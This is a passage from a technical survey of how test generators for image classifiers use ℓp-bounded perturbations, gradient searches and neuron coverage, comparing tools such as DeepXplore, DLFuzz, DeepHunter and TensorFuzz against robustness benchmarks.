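For example, if δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), its ℓ0 size is 2, its ℓ1 size 0.7, its ℓ2 size 0.5 and its ℓ∞ size 0.4. (ℓ0 does not come from the formula, and it isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.)

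The ℓp ball of radius ε around a seed is the set of all images within distance ε of it. Which images it contains depends heavily on the norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks that classify photographs, has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. The table gives examples for an image of this size. The limits on ℓ0 and ℓ1 are only for illustration.

| Limit | A change inside the ball | A change outside the ball |
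|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 ≤ 100 pixels | 100 pixels take on any colours at all | every pixel becomes very slightly brighter |
| ℓ1 ≤ 10 | three black pixels turn white | every value rises by 1/255 |
| ℓ2 ≤ 3 | three black pixels turn white | every value rises by 3/255 |
| ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 | every value moves up or down by 8/255 | one black pixel turns white |

The fraction 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image, which stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 lets every value move by eight steps. If all of them do, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is

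√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2.

This is about four times the ℓ2 limit of 3 that Dunn and colleagues call typical for ImageNet. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 3 spread evenly over the image moves each value by 3/388 ≈ 0.0077, or about 2/255. The same limit also allows three pixels to change from black to white, because nine values then change by 1 and √9 = 3. The ℓ∞ ball excludes that change, so neither ball contains the other.

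The same ℓ2 limit also allows a smaller average change per value in larger images. A perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 3, spread evenly, changes each value by about 14/255 in a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image and by less than 1/255 in a 512-by-512 image.

The choice of ε also varies widely. The DeepConcolic experiments used limits of 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 100 pixels for ℓ0 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues defend a similar limit of 0.25 for MNIST by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit after such a change. This argument does not apply to the colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

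Label preservation is easiest to defend for the smallest perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an ordinary digital image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to one. DeepConcolic found some failures at the smallest distances possible in a stored image, 1/255 under ℓ∞ and a single pixel under ℓ0. These failures are hard to dismiss even if DeepConcolic's distance limits were too large.

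None of the norms matches human perception exactly. Carlini and Wagner say so and decline to name the best one. Both 2018 papers on testing report that there is no agreement on which norm to use.

### Searching for a failure

The borrowed label gives an expected answer for every image in the ball, but there are far too many images to try. With ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255, most values in a stored image can take 17 levels, so the number of images in a typical ball around a 224-by-224 colour image has more than 185,000 digits. Generators therefore commonly use the network to work out which changes are most likely to produce a wrong answer.

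A standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used as their main tool. It works as follows:

1. Start from the seed or from a random image in the ball.
2. Compute the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the seed's label a low probability. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.05 for a probability of 95% and 3 for a probability of 5%.
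3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For each value, the gradient shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly.
4. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project the image back into the ball if it has left it. Under ℓ∞, this means moving any value that is more than ε from its original back to the limit. Under ℓ2, it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its size is ε. Also keep all values between 0 and 1.
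6. Run the network on the result. If the answer is no longer the seed's label, stop and report a failure. Otherwise return to step 2, unless the allotted number of steps has run out.

For the ℓ∞ ball, one round of steps 3 to 5 is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*))),

where *L* is the loss, *y* is the seed's label, ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient and Π is the projection. (The method raises the loss but has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) Training uses nearly the same calculation. In training, the developers' software adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on fixed images, while here the parameters stay fixed and the image changes.

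Suppose one pixel value starts at 0.500, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, and its gradient stays positive. After four steps the value reaches the limit of 0.531. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, but the projection returns it to 0.531. The other 150,527 values follow the same rule, each moving up or down according to its own gradient.

The loss can include other goals, such as a high probability for "dog" when the tester wants that particular answer. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is a much quicker version that takes a single step of size ε. With ε = 0.25, it gave a simple MNIST classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

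### Why tiny changes are enough

It may seem surprising that nearly invisible changes can alter an answer. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it using a linear classifier, which is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose such a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs by computing a score

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

and answering "cat" if the score is positive. The numbers *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are its weights. A perturbation δ changes the score by *w*₁δ₁ + … + *w*ₙδₙ. If no value may move by more than ε, the way to lower the score the most is to decrease each value with a positive weight by ε and increase each value with a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

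ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Take a 224-by-224 colour image and suppose that all 150,528 weights have size 0.001, some positive and some negative. With ε = 8/255, each value contributes only about 0.00003 to the fall, but together they contribute

8/255 × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7.

Suppose the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function and gives the seed a score of 3, which is a 95% probability of "cat". The perturbation changes no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range, but it lowers the score to about −1.7 and the probability of "cat" to 15%, so the classifier answers "dog".

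The effect depends on all the changes pushing the score the same way. If each value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically change by only about 0.012, nearly 400 times less. This is why adding random noise to images is a poor way to find failures. The effect also depends on the number of values. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image has only 784 values, so with the same weights and ε, its score could fall by at most 0.025.

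Whether a seed passes also depends on the choice of ball. Under ℓ2 ≤ 3, the score can fall by at most 3 times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, or about 1.2, so the same seed would keep a positive score and pass.

Goodfellow and colleagues found the effect in a linear classifier they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images and 99% of images altered with ε = 0.25. To a person, the pattern they added looked unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

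Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over short distances because designers choose components that make networks easy to train. For a tester, they differ from linear classifiers mainly in how hard it is to find the worst image in the ℓ∞ ball. One step of size ε reaches it for a linear classifier, but a neural network's gradient changes from one image to the next, so the search has to take small steps and may never reach it.

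### What a pass means

If the search ends without changing the network's answer, the seed passes. Passing does not prove that the network gives the seed's label to every image in the ball, though a single failure would disprove it.

For the linear classifier, the tester can subtract the greatest possible fall from the seed's score. If the result is still positive, this proves that the ball contains no failure. A neural network has no such simple formula, and Mądry and colleagues write that one can never be certain a given search has found the worst case. To check whether their own search was missing something, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that similar searches would do no better, but they acknowledge that an isolated, much worse image could still exist.

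A weak search can make a network look much more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one, had cut the success rate of previously published searches from 95% of images to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger searches, which found failures for every image they tried on the distilled networks.

Researchers can deliberately hide failures from gradient searches. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to answer wrongly at chosen points inside ℓ∞ balls and correctly at the other points that a search would visit. They discarded every case in which a stronger search could find a failure, which left 206 hidden failures. A tester using the same search would have passed all 206 seeds. Since Zhou and colleagues built these networks to contain hidden failures, the number doesn't measure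 how often such failures occur in ordinary networks.

The alternative to searching is formal verification, which tries to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which each problem consists of a network, a property to check, such as a constant answer within a ball, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong result and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem.

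Verification tools can also be faulty, and the organisers generally don't know the right result in advance. A false proof can be exposed if another tool finds a counterexample, but otherwise it may go unnoticed. In the 2023 competition, a tool called Marabou reported that it had proved every property in one set of problems, and no other tool had found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external program that Marabou used. Zhou and colleagues created their hidden failures to catch errors like this and found bugs in three leading tools, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition.

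Even a correct proof that the network answers "cat" throughout the ball doesn't establish that "cat" is the right label for every image in it. If the ball contains an image that people would call a dog, the same proof shows that the network gets that image wrong.

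## Which test generators stay inside an ℓp ball

Dunn and colleagues base their 2021 paper on the claim that test generators for neural networks change a labelled image within an ℓp ball and reuse its label. Their abstract says this of existing methods in general, but they are more careful in the body of the paper, where they write that most methods take one of two approaches. The more common approach is to limit the size of the pixel changes under an ℓp norm, typically ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The other is to alter a labelled image only in specific ways that the method's designers chose by hand, such as adding fog, changing the contrast or adding black squares.

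Dunn and colleagues cite nine works in their introduction as examples of ways to alter an image. Two make undetectable pixel changes, four use transformations such as shifts and rotations, one adds noise and blur, and two work with more abstract representations of the image. Only the first two clearly fit the claimed reliance on ℓp-bounded pixel perturbations. But the nine are illustrations, not a sample, and the paper does not count tools. Dunn and colleagues also have in mind research on adversarial examples, a large field in which small pixel changes are the most popular method.

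Checking the main tools one by one is more informative, because a tool can apply an ℓp limit to only some of its images, or use the limit for something other than justifying giving a perturbed image the original's label.

### DeepXplore

DeepXplore fits the claim worst, although it is the oldest of these tools. When Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced it, they already objected to invisible perturbations. Such perturbations reveal only some kinds of error, they argued, but larger ones visibly change the image, so a person has to check what the right answer is. They wanted visible changes without the checking. For images, DeepXplore allows three kinds:

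- Lighting: every pixel value rises or falls by the same amount.
- One rectangle: the values change only inside a small rectangle, which DeepXplore can place anywhere. This imitates something blocking part of the camera lens.
- Many patches: tiny patches across the image get darker, like dirt on the lens.

None of these has an ℓp limit; pixel values only have to stay between 0 and 255. A lighting change can therefore make an image much darker than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would allow. But it shifts all the values in the same direction, so it can't produce the patterned noise of a typical adversarial example, which raises some values and lowers others.

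DeepXplore gets its expected answer from other networks. It needs at least two networks for the same task, and Pei and colleagues used three for each dataset. The search works as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled image that all the networks classify the same way, say as "car".
2. Choose one of the networks at random.
3. Compute which pixel changes would make the chosen network less confident of "car" while keeping the others confident.
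4. Adjust these changes to fit the permitted kind, such as lighting, and apply them.
5. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, report the image. Otherwise return to step 3.

In step 3, DeepXplore follows the gradient of

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*),

where *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to the original label *c*, *j* is the chosen network, and the sum runs over all the other networks. The last term rewards activity in a part of the network that earlier tests left inactive. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three goals.

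Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test 15 networks, including some that detect malicious files. Using lighting changes alone and 2,000 seeds per run, it found 827 to 1,968 disagreements for each of the three MNIST networks and 1,969 to 1,996 for each of the three ImageNet networks. In one example, a network for a self-driving car correctly steered left at a bend in the road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker.

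### Agreement among networks as an oracle

DeepXplore doesn't need an ℓp ball because it uses other networks as pseudo-oracles for the one under test. If two networks disagree about an image that has exactly one correct label, at least one of them is wrong, so the tester doesn't have to assume that the image kept the seed's label.

The tester must assume that the image is still valid and has only one correct label. When a photograph is too dark for anyone to recognise, networks can disagree about it without either answer being right or wrong. The search also targets images where the networks' boundaries between two categories differ, and people may find some of those images ambiguous too.

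Pei and colleagues label generated images for retraining by majority vote among the networks. When they added 100 of these images to the training data of three MNIST networks, accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than it did with the same number of randomly chosen images or adversarial examples. This is some evidence that the votes were mostly right, at least for handwritten digits.

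Like any pseudo-oracle, the other networks cannot reveal a mistake they share with the network under test. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unimportant in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Their own ImageNet networks are a poor example of independence, since all three learned from the same dataset and two of them, VGG-16 and VGG-19, are versions of one design with different numbers of layers.

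Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, ran DeepXplore's published code and saw some wrong answers pass because all the networks gave similar answers, and some correct answers count as failures. They don't report how often either happened. They add that many tasks have no set of accurate networks to compare, and that where several exist, the same experts may have built them using the same methods.

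Pei and colleagues showed how much DeepXplore depends on differences between networks by comparing a small MNIST network with variants trained on slightly different data. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, DeepXplore needed about 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. It needed 616 when they differed by 100 images, and it found none within 1,000 steps when they differed by one.

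### Tools that limit the distance

Most of the tools that followed in 2018 dropped the extra networks and returned to some kind of distance limit, which they use in quite different ways.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapts for neural networks a form of fuzzing that had found many serious bugs in conventional software. The fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs and alters them at random. If an altered input makes the program do something new, the fuzzer adds it to the collection and alters it further. TensorFuzz alters images by adding random noise. The tester can leave the total change from the original image unrestricted or set an ℓ∞ limit on it.

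In their first TensorFuzz experiment, Odena and Goodfellow used an implicit oracle. They trained an MNIST classifier with deliberately unsafe arithmetic and looked for images that made it produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. That output is wrong for any image, so the test doesn't depend on the image's label. TensorFuzz found such an image in each of ten runs, while ten runs of purely random search, with 100,000 samples each, found none.

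In a second experiment, Odena and Goodfellow compared a classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two gave the same answer for all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz then searched within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 from the seeds and found disagreements for 70% of the seeds it tried. The verdict comes from comparing the two versions, so the test doesn't need the ball to preserve the seed's label, as a typical ℓp-bounded test does. Odena and Goodfellow set the limit because images near a seed almost always belong clearly to some category, and a disagreement about meaningless noise would be less interesting.

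*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) is closer to the standard argument. To avoid DeepXplore's need for several similar networks, it compares a network's prediction for an altered image with the same network's prediction for the seed image. It uses gradients to lower the probability of the original label, raise the probabilities of the next four most likely labels and activate ten chosen parts of the network. Guo and colleagues argue that the changes are too small to see.

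DLFuzz applies its ℓ2 limit of 0.02 only to the images it keeps and alters further. If an altered image gets a different answer, DLFuzz records it as a failure whatever its distance. For two of the MNIST networks, the recorded failures had average distances of 0.28 and 0.27, more than ten times the limit. For the three ImageNet networks, the averages were between 0.010 and 0.017. Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 failures and found none in which the object had changed.

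These distances are not comparable with the ℓ2 limit of 3 that Dunn and colleagues call typical for ImageNet. Guo and colleagues got an average of 0.08 for DeepXplore's ImageNet images using the same measure, although they describe those changes as visible. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary ℓ2 distance of 0.08 is too small for even one pixel value to change by a tenth of its range. Guo and colleagues must have scaled the distance, perhaps by the size of the image vector.

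DeepHunter has the most elaborate rule. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, describe the difficulty that every such tool faces: small changes produce few failures, while large ones produce many that are likely to be meaningless. They use eight transformations in two groups. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move pixels around (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). DeepHunter may apply the pixel-value changes repeatedly, as long as the result meets one of two conditions:

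- Fewer than α × *n* pixels have changed, where *n* is the number of pixels. Those pixels may then take any value.
- No pixel value has changed by as much as β × 255.

The settings α and β lie between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.02 and β is 0.2. In a 28-by-28 image, DeepHunter could change up to 15 pixels from black to white, or all 784 pixels by up to 50 steps of brightness each. It could not change 100 pixels by 60 steps each. The permitted images are therefore the union of an ℓ0 ball and an ℓ∞ ball.

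The four transformations that move pixels don't have to meet either condition. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel can turn white pixels at its edge black, which is the largest possible ℓ∞ change, even though the digit looks the same. Xie and colleagues assume that one such transformation, with suitable settings, preserves the meaning. They allow only one per seed because several in a row are more likely to make the image meaningless. After rotating a seed, DeepHunter measures any further pixel changes from the rotated seed, because measuring them from its own latest output would let the changes accumulate.

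Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* that DeepFault borrows a technique for locating faults in conventional programs. It compares the network's internal activity during passed and failed tests, and gives higher suspicion scores to the parts more closely linked to failures. It then alters images within an ℓ∞ limit to activate the most suspicious parts as strongly as possible.

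| Tool | Permitted change | Limit | What guides the search | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | lighting, one rectangle or many dark patches | no ℓp limit | gradients that favour disagreement and neuron coverage | the answer of the other networks |
| TensorFuzz | random noise | optional ℓ∞ limit, 0.4 in one MNIST experiment | new patterns of internal activity | a valid number, or the answer of the 32-bit version |
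| DLFuzz | pixel changes based on gradients | scaled ℓ2 distance below 0.02, only for images it alters further | gradients that favour other labels and neuron coverage | the network's own answer for the seed |
| DeepHunter | contrast, brightness, blur and noise, plus at most one shift, scaling, shear or rotation | ℓ0 below α × *n* or ℓ∞ below β × 255, only for pixel-value changes | a choice of six coverage measures | the same as for the seed |
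| DeepFault | pixel changes that activate suspicious parts of the network | ℓ∞ limit | suspicion scores | the seed's label |

### Neuron coverage

Several of these tools try to increase neuron coverage, a measure that Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore. A neural network is made up of neurons, small units that each combine the numbers they receive into one output. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold *t*. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one image in the test set *T* activates:

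coverage(*T*) = (number of neurons with output above *t* for some *x* in *T*) / (number of neurons).

If a set of test images pushes four of a network's six neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75, the coverage is 67% at *t* = 0 and 17% at *t* = 0.75.

Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. If the tests never run a line, they can't reveal a fault in it. Code coverage is useless for neural networks because almost any image runs all the code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random images ran every line of each program they tested but activated no more than about a third of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

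At low thresholds, neuron coverage can be easy to achieve. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 random MNIST images activate close to 100% of the neurons in an MNIST classifier. Sekhon and Fleming needed only two images to activate all 52 neurons of LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0. They went on to find many more wrong answers after coverage reached 100%, so full coverage did not mean the testing was complete.

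Coverage guides a tool's search without expanding the set of images it can test. If a tool limits changes to ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255, every image it can test lies in that ball, however many neurons it activates. Pei and colleagues motivate coverage with the example of a network that tells faces from cars and might mistake a clown for a car, because few of the test images show a red nose. A search inside a small ball might find faint noise that activates the neurons for "nose" and "red" together, but it wouldn't show the network a clown. Coverage doesn't provide a correct label either, so a tool that searched outside the ball would need another source for one.

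DeepXplore does not confine its images to an ℓp ball, and its coverage term seems to push them further from their seeds. Pei and colleagues ran it on MNIST three times with the term and three times without. With the term, the average ℓ1 distance from the seed was 7% to 30% higher, and DeepXplore found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements between the networks. They present the greater distance as greater diversity, but a set of very similar images could also score highly, because they measured each image's distance from its seed rather than from the other generated images.

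Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested directly whether more coverage gives better tests. They took two standard searches for adversarial examples, projected gradient descent and the one by Carlini and Wagner, and added a term that rewards more varied activity in each layer of the network. Both searches used the ℓ∞ norm, with limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for projected gradient descent. By varying the settings, Harel-Canada and colleagues produced 2,095 sets of test images, more than 200,000 images in all, for eight networks. They then checked how coverage correlated with three properties of each set. For each property they obtained 64 results:

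| Property of the test images | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share that make the network fail | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness, measured automatically | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of the network's answers over the labels | 3 | 21 |

Test sets with higher coverage thus tended to contain fewer failures, and their images tended to be less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues write in their abstract that higher coverage "leads to" these results, but they later make clear that they found a correlation and don't claim that coverage is useless. They warn against making coverage the goal of the search. Some of the effect may arise simply because a search with two goals makes less progress on each. They also counted only successful attacks with small ℓ∞ changes as failures, so their results don't rule out that coverage helps find other kinds of failure when a tool is allowed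 to make larger changes.

More recent coverage measures seem to change the results little. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven of them on four image datasets. Retraining on the images found with each measure made the networks more robust by broadly similar amounts. The slowest measure averaged 52.5 hours per run, while the fastest, which uses each category's average internal representation, took about two hours.

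### How many tools use an ℓp ball

Six of the tools described so far predate Dunn and colleagues' published claim: the five in the table and DeepConcolic, which discards any image too far from every labelled one. Five of the six use an ℓp distance somewhere, but only DeepConcolic and DeepFault use one to limit all their test images. DeepHunter exempts shifts and rotations, DLFuzz exempts the failures it records, and TensorFuzz leaves the limit to the tester.

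DeepHunter fits two categories, so how one sorts the tools matters. Dunn and colleagues list it among the works that use transformations such as rotation, and Mzoughi and colleagues list it among the tools that perturb pixels and note its ℓ0 and ℓ∞ limits.

Surveys don't easily provide a better count. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers that appeared between October 2017 and April 2025. It includes papers for their contribution to coverage-guided testing, not for how their tools change images. Some of the papers don't generate images, because the survey also covers ways to measure coverage and choose among existing tests. A share calculated from the 89 would also miss generators that don't use coverage, including most searches for adversarial examples.

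Authors often describe generators by how they search instead of by which changes they permit. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes two earlier fuzzers this way. DeepSmartFuzzer uses a tree search to choose a series of changes that maximises coverage, and DeepEvolution evolves a population of transformations that preserve an image's meaning. Neither description shows whether the tool has an ℓp limit. A transformation that preserves meaning could be a tiny pixel change or a large rotation.

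Mzoughi and colleagues compare four tools, and their table gives an ℓp limit for two of them, DeepHunter and DeepFault. They class the other two, SINVAD and AdvGAN, as generative because both use a network that learned to produce images or parts of images. AdvGAN is hard to place because its network produces a perturbation, which AdvGAN adds to the pixels of an existing image while trying to keep the result visually similar. Counting it as a pixel-changing tool raises the share of such tools from two in four to three in four.

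Mzoughi and colleagues picked the four tools to represent both approaches, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole field. They adapted DeepHunter, DeepFault and AdvGAN to ImageNet photographs of 300 by 300 pixels, but could not get SINVAD to work on them. This suggests one reason pixel-changing tools remain in use, since a tool that only adjusts existing pixels doesn't have to learn what a thousand kinds of object look like.

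Vekariya and colleagues took a different approach with FuzzInsight, which is based on DeepHunter but has no distance limits. Its images can therefore leave the ℓp ball. They write that earlier fuzzers often used strict ℓp limits to discard images that had changed too much, but that these limits also exclude fog, rain, motion blur and large changes in lighting. Such effects change the whole image and are likely to occur in footage from a car's camera. FuzzInsight still gives each generated image the label of its seed, so without a distance limit, the tester has to trust that the designers kept the fog thin enough for the object to remain visible.

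"Nearly all" was too strong in 2021 if it refers to named testing tools, because DeepXplore was an exception from the start and DeepHunter was a partial one. Dunn and colleagues' word, "most", is easier to defend, especially if searches for adversarial examples count as test generators. Several testing papers use these searches that way, according to *RobOT* (2021), and the standard searches keep the ℓp size of the change small. It would have been safer still to make the broader claim that most generators altered an existing image and assumed that its label stayed the same, whether they limited the change by a norm or by a list of permitted transformations.

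The evidence supports saying that many test generators in 2026 stay inside an ℓp ball, but not that nearly all do. Two of the four tools in the 2025 comparison have an explicit ℓp limit, and Vekariya and colleagues write that earlier tools "often" used such limits. Neither source shows that the share has fallen since 2021, because nobody measured it properly then. But published tools can now generate tests outside the ball, so designers who put an ℓp limit in a new fuzzer do so by choice.

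## Why the ℓp ball became the usual choice

Designers chose an ℓp limit for several reasons. Every image in the ball can take the original image's label as its expected answer, and gradient searches and formal verifiers handle the ball easily. Researchers studying adversarial examples had also settled on it and published scores that others could try to beat. Only the first reason bears on whether a reported failure is real. The others are matters of convenience or habit, and would apply even if half of the borrowed labels were wrong.

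### Free labels

Dunn and colleagues write that asking people to label every test input costs too much, and that testing within the ball avoids this cost because each perturbed input is given its seed's label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this reuse of labels "label propagation" and write that automatic evaluation is difficult outside the ball.

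Nearly all images are outside it. Under ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can vary over at most 16/255 of its range, so the ball fills at most

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴

of the space of possible images. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but it also contains nearly every other photograph of a cat.

Test generators start from a labelled image so that they can reuse its label for the altered version. They could also reuse the label after slightly brightening or rotating the image, so label reuse doesn't explain why they measure the change with an ℓp norm.

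### From adversarial examples to software tests

The norms came from research on adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image *x*, chose a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest perturbation *r* that would produce it:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with all values of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1.

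Szegedy and colleagues searched for small changes that caused misclassification and reported their size, without setting a limit ε in advance. For one ImageNet network, the typical change per value was 0.0065, less than two steps of brightness. On MNIST, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while much smaller changes found by the search reduced it to 0%. They had expected networks to resist such changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". They stated this premise of label preservation without testing it.

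Goodfellow and colleagues switched to ℓ∞ in 2014 and fixed ε in advance. Their argument from the precision of digital images supports only changes below about 1/255. On ImageNet they stayed close to this limit with ε = 0.007, which matched the smallest step of a stored image after the network had rescaled it. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25, about 64 times 1/255, which needed the separate argument about ink. Gilmer and colleagues credit this paper with making the error rate inside a norm ball a standard measure, but add that it was meant as a toy problem, easy to evaluate, whose solution would hopefully carry over to other problems. Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers, so their account of its purpose is probably reliable.

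By 2016 researchers agreed on using ℓp norms but not on which one. Wang and colleagues list seven earlier studies of adversarial examples. Three used ℓ2, three used ℓ∞, two used ℓ0 and two used ℓ1, with some using more than one norm. Carlini and Wagner built separate searches for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because most existing work had used one of these. They relied on earlier work suggesting that the norms were reasonable approximations of human perception. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest change that caused a misclassification and did not set a maximum size ε.

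Mądry and colleagues turned the ball into a training goal in 2017. They wanted network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where the average runs over labelled images *x* with labels *y*, and *L* is the loss. The inner maximum is the search for the worst image in the ball, and the outer minimum is adversarial training, which adjusts the network to do as well as possible on those worst images. The label *y* of the seed appears in the formula for every perturbed image, so the network learns to treat the borrowed label as correct.

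They used ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They justified the ball briefly, saying that others had recently studied it as a natural choice and that better measures of perceptual similarity could come later. They also pointed out that ε can be too large. If every pixel value may move by more than 0.5, the search can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. An earlier paper had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

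| Work | Norm | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | ℓ2 | none; they sought the smallest change that worked |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | ℓ∞ | 0.25 for MNIST, 0.1 for rescaled CIFAR-10 images, 0.007 for ImageNet |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | none; they sought the smallest change that worked |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | ℓ∞ | 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 |

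Software testers adopted this work almost immediately. In 2018, Sun and colleagues used adversarial examples as a stand-in for bugs when measuring how many bugs their method found. Testers who did this adopted both the norm and an idea of what a fault looks like. Goodfellow, who helped write the 2013 and 2014 papers, later helped write the testing tool TensorFuzz. Daniel Kroening co-wrote both the 2018 paper by Sun and colleagues and the 2021 paper in which Dunn and colleagues criticise testing inside the ball.

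### Convenient mathematics

The ball also makes failures quick to find. Training on adversarial examples was impractical at first because the search by Szegedy and colleagues was too slow to repeat throughout training. The single-step search of Goodfellow and colleagues was fast enough to produce new examples continuously during training. Training on these examples cut one MNIST network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

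Pixel perturbations are preferred partly because they are simpler to implement than other gradient-based changes. Dunn and colleagues follow gradients through a second network that generates images, which lets them change an object's shape or texture, but they need a generator already trained on the right kind of image. For the ℓ∞ ball, the software needs only the seed and ε, and it keeps the image inside the ball by limiting each pixel's change to ε. It doesn't have to identify which pixels show an object, whereas a tool that turns a dog's fur green must first find the fur.

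Some norms are more convenient than others, and ℓ2 and ℓ∞ became the most studied. The ℓ0 size of a perturbation is the number of pixels it changes, so it jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running their ℓ2 search repeatedly, freezing the pixels that mattered least after each run until only a small set was left to change.

A search runs equally well whether or not the borrowed label is right, so this convenience is no evidence that the label is correct. The convenience is also limited to finding failures. Computing a network's exact robustness inside an ℓp ball is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases, and researchers rely on searches that may miss the worst image. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that proved weaker than their designers had reported once others attacked them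 with better searches.

### Comparable scores

RobustBench is a public ranking of networks that its organisers set up partly to deal with such overestimates. They write that it is still unclear which methods work, despite more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness. They began with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because researchers had studied these most. They test every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four searches. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which AutoAttack finds no mislabelled image in the ball. Since AutoAttack can miss failures, the organisers also accept results from searches designed for a particular network.

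Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results for all 186 networks in RobustBench's four ℓp rankings. The averages in July 2026 were:

| Images and ball | Networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 ≤ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ ≤ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

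CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

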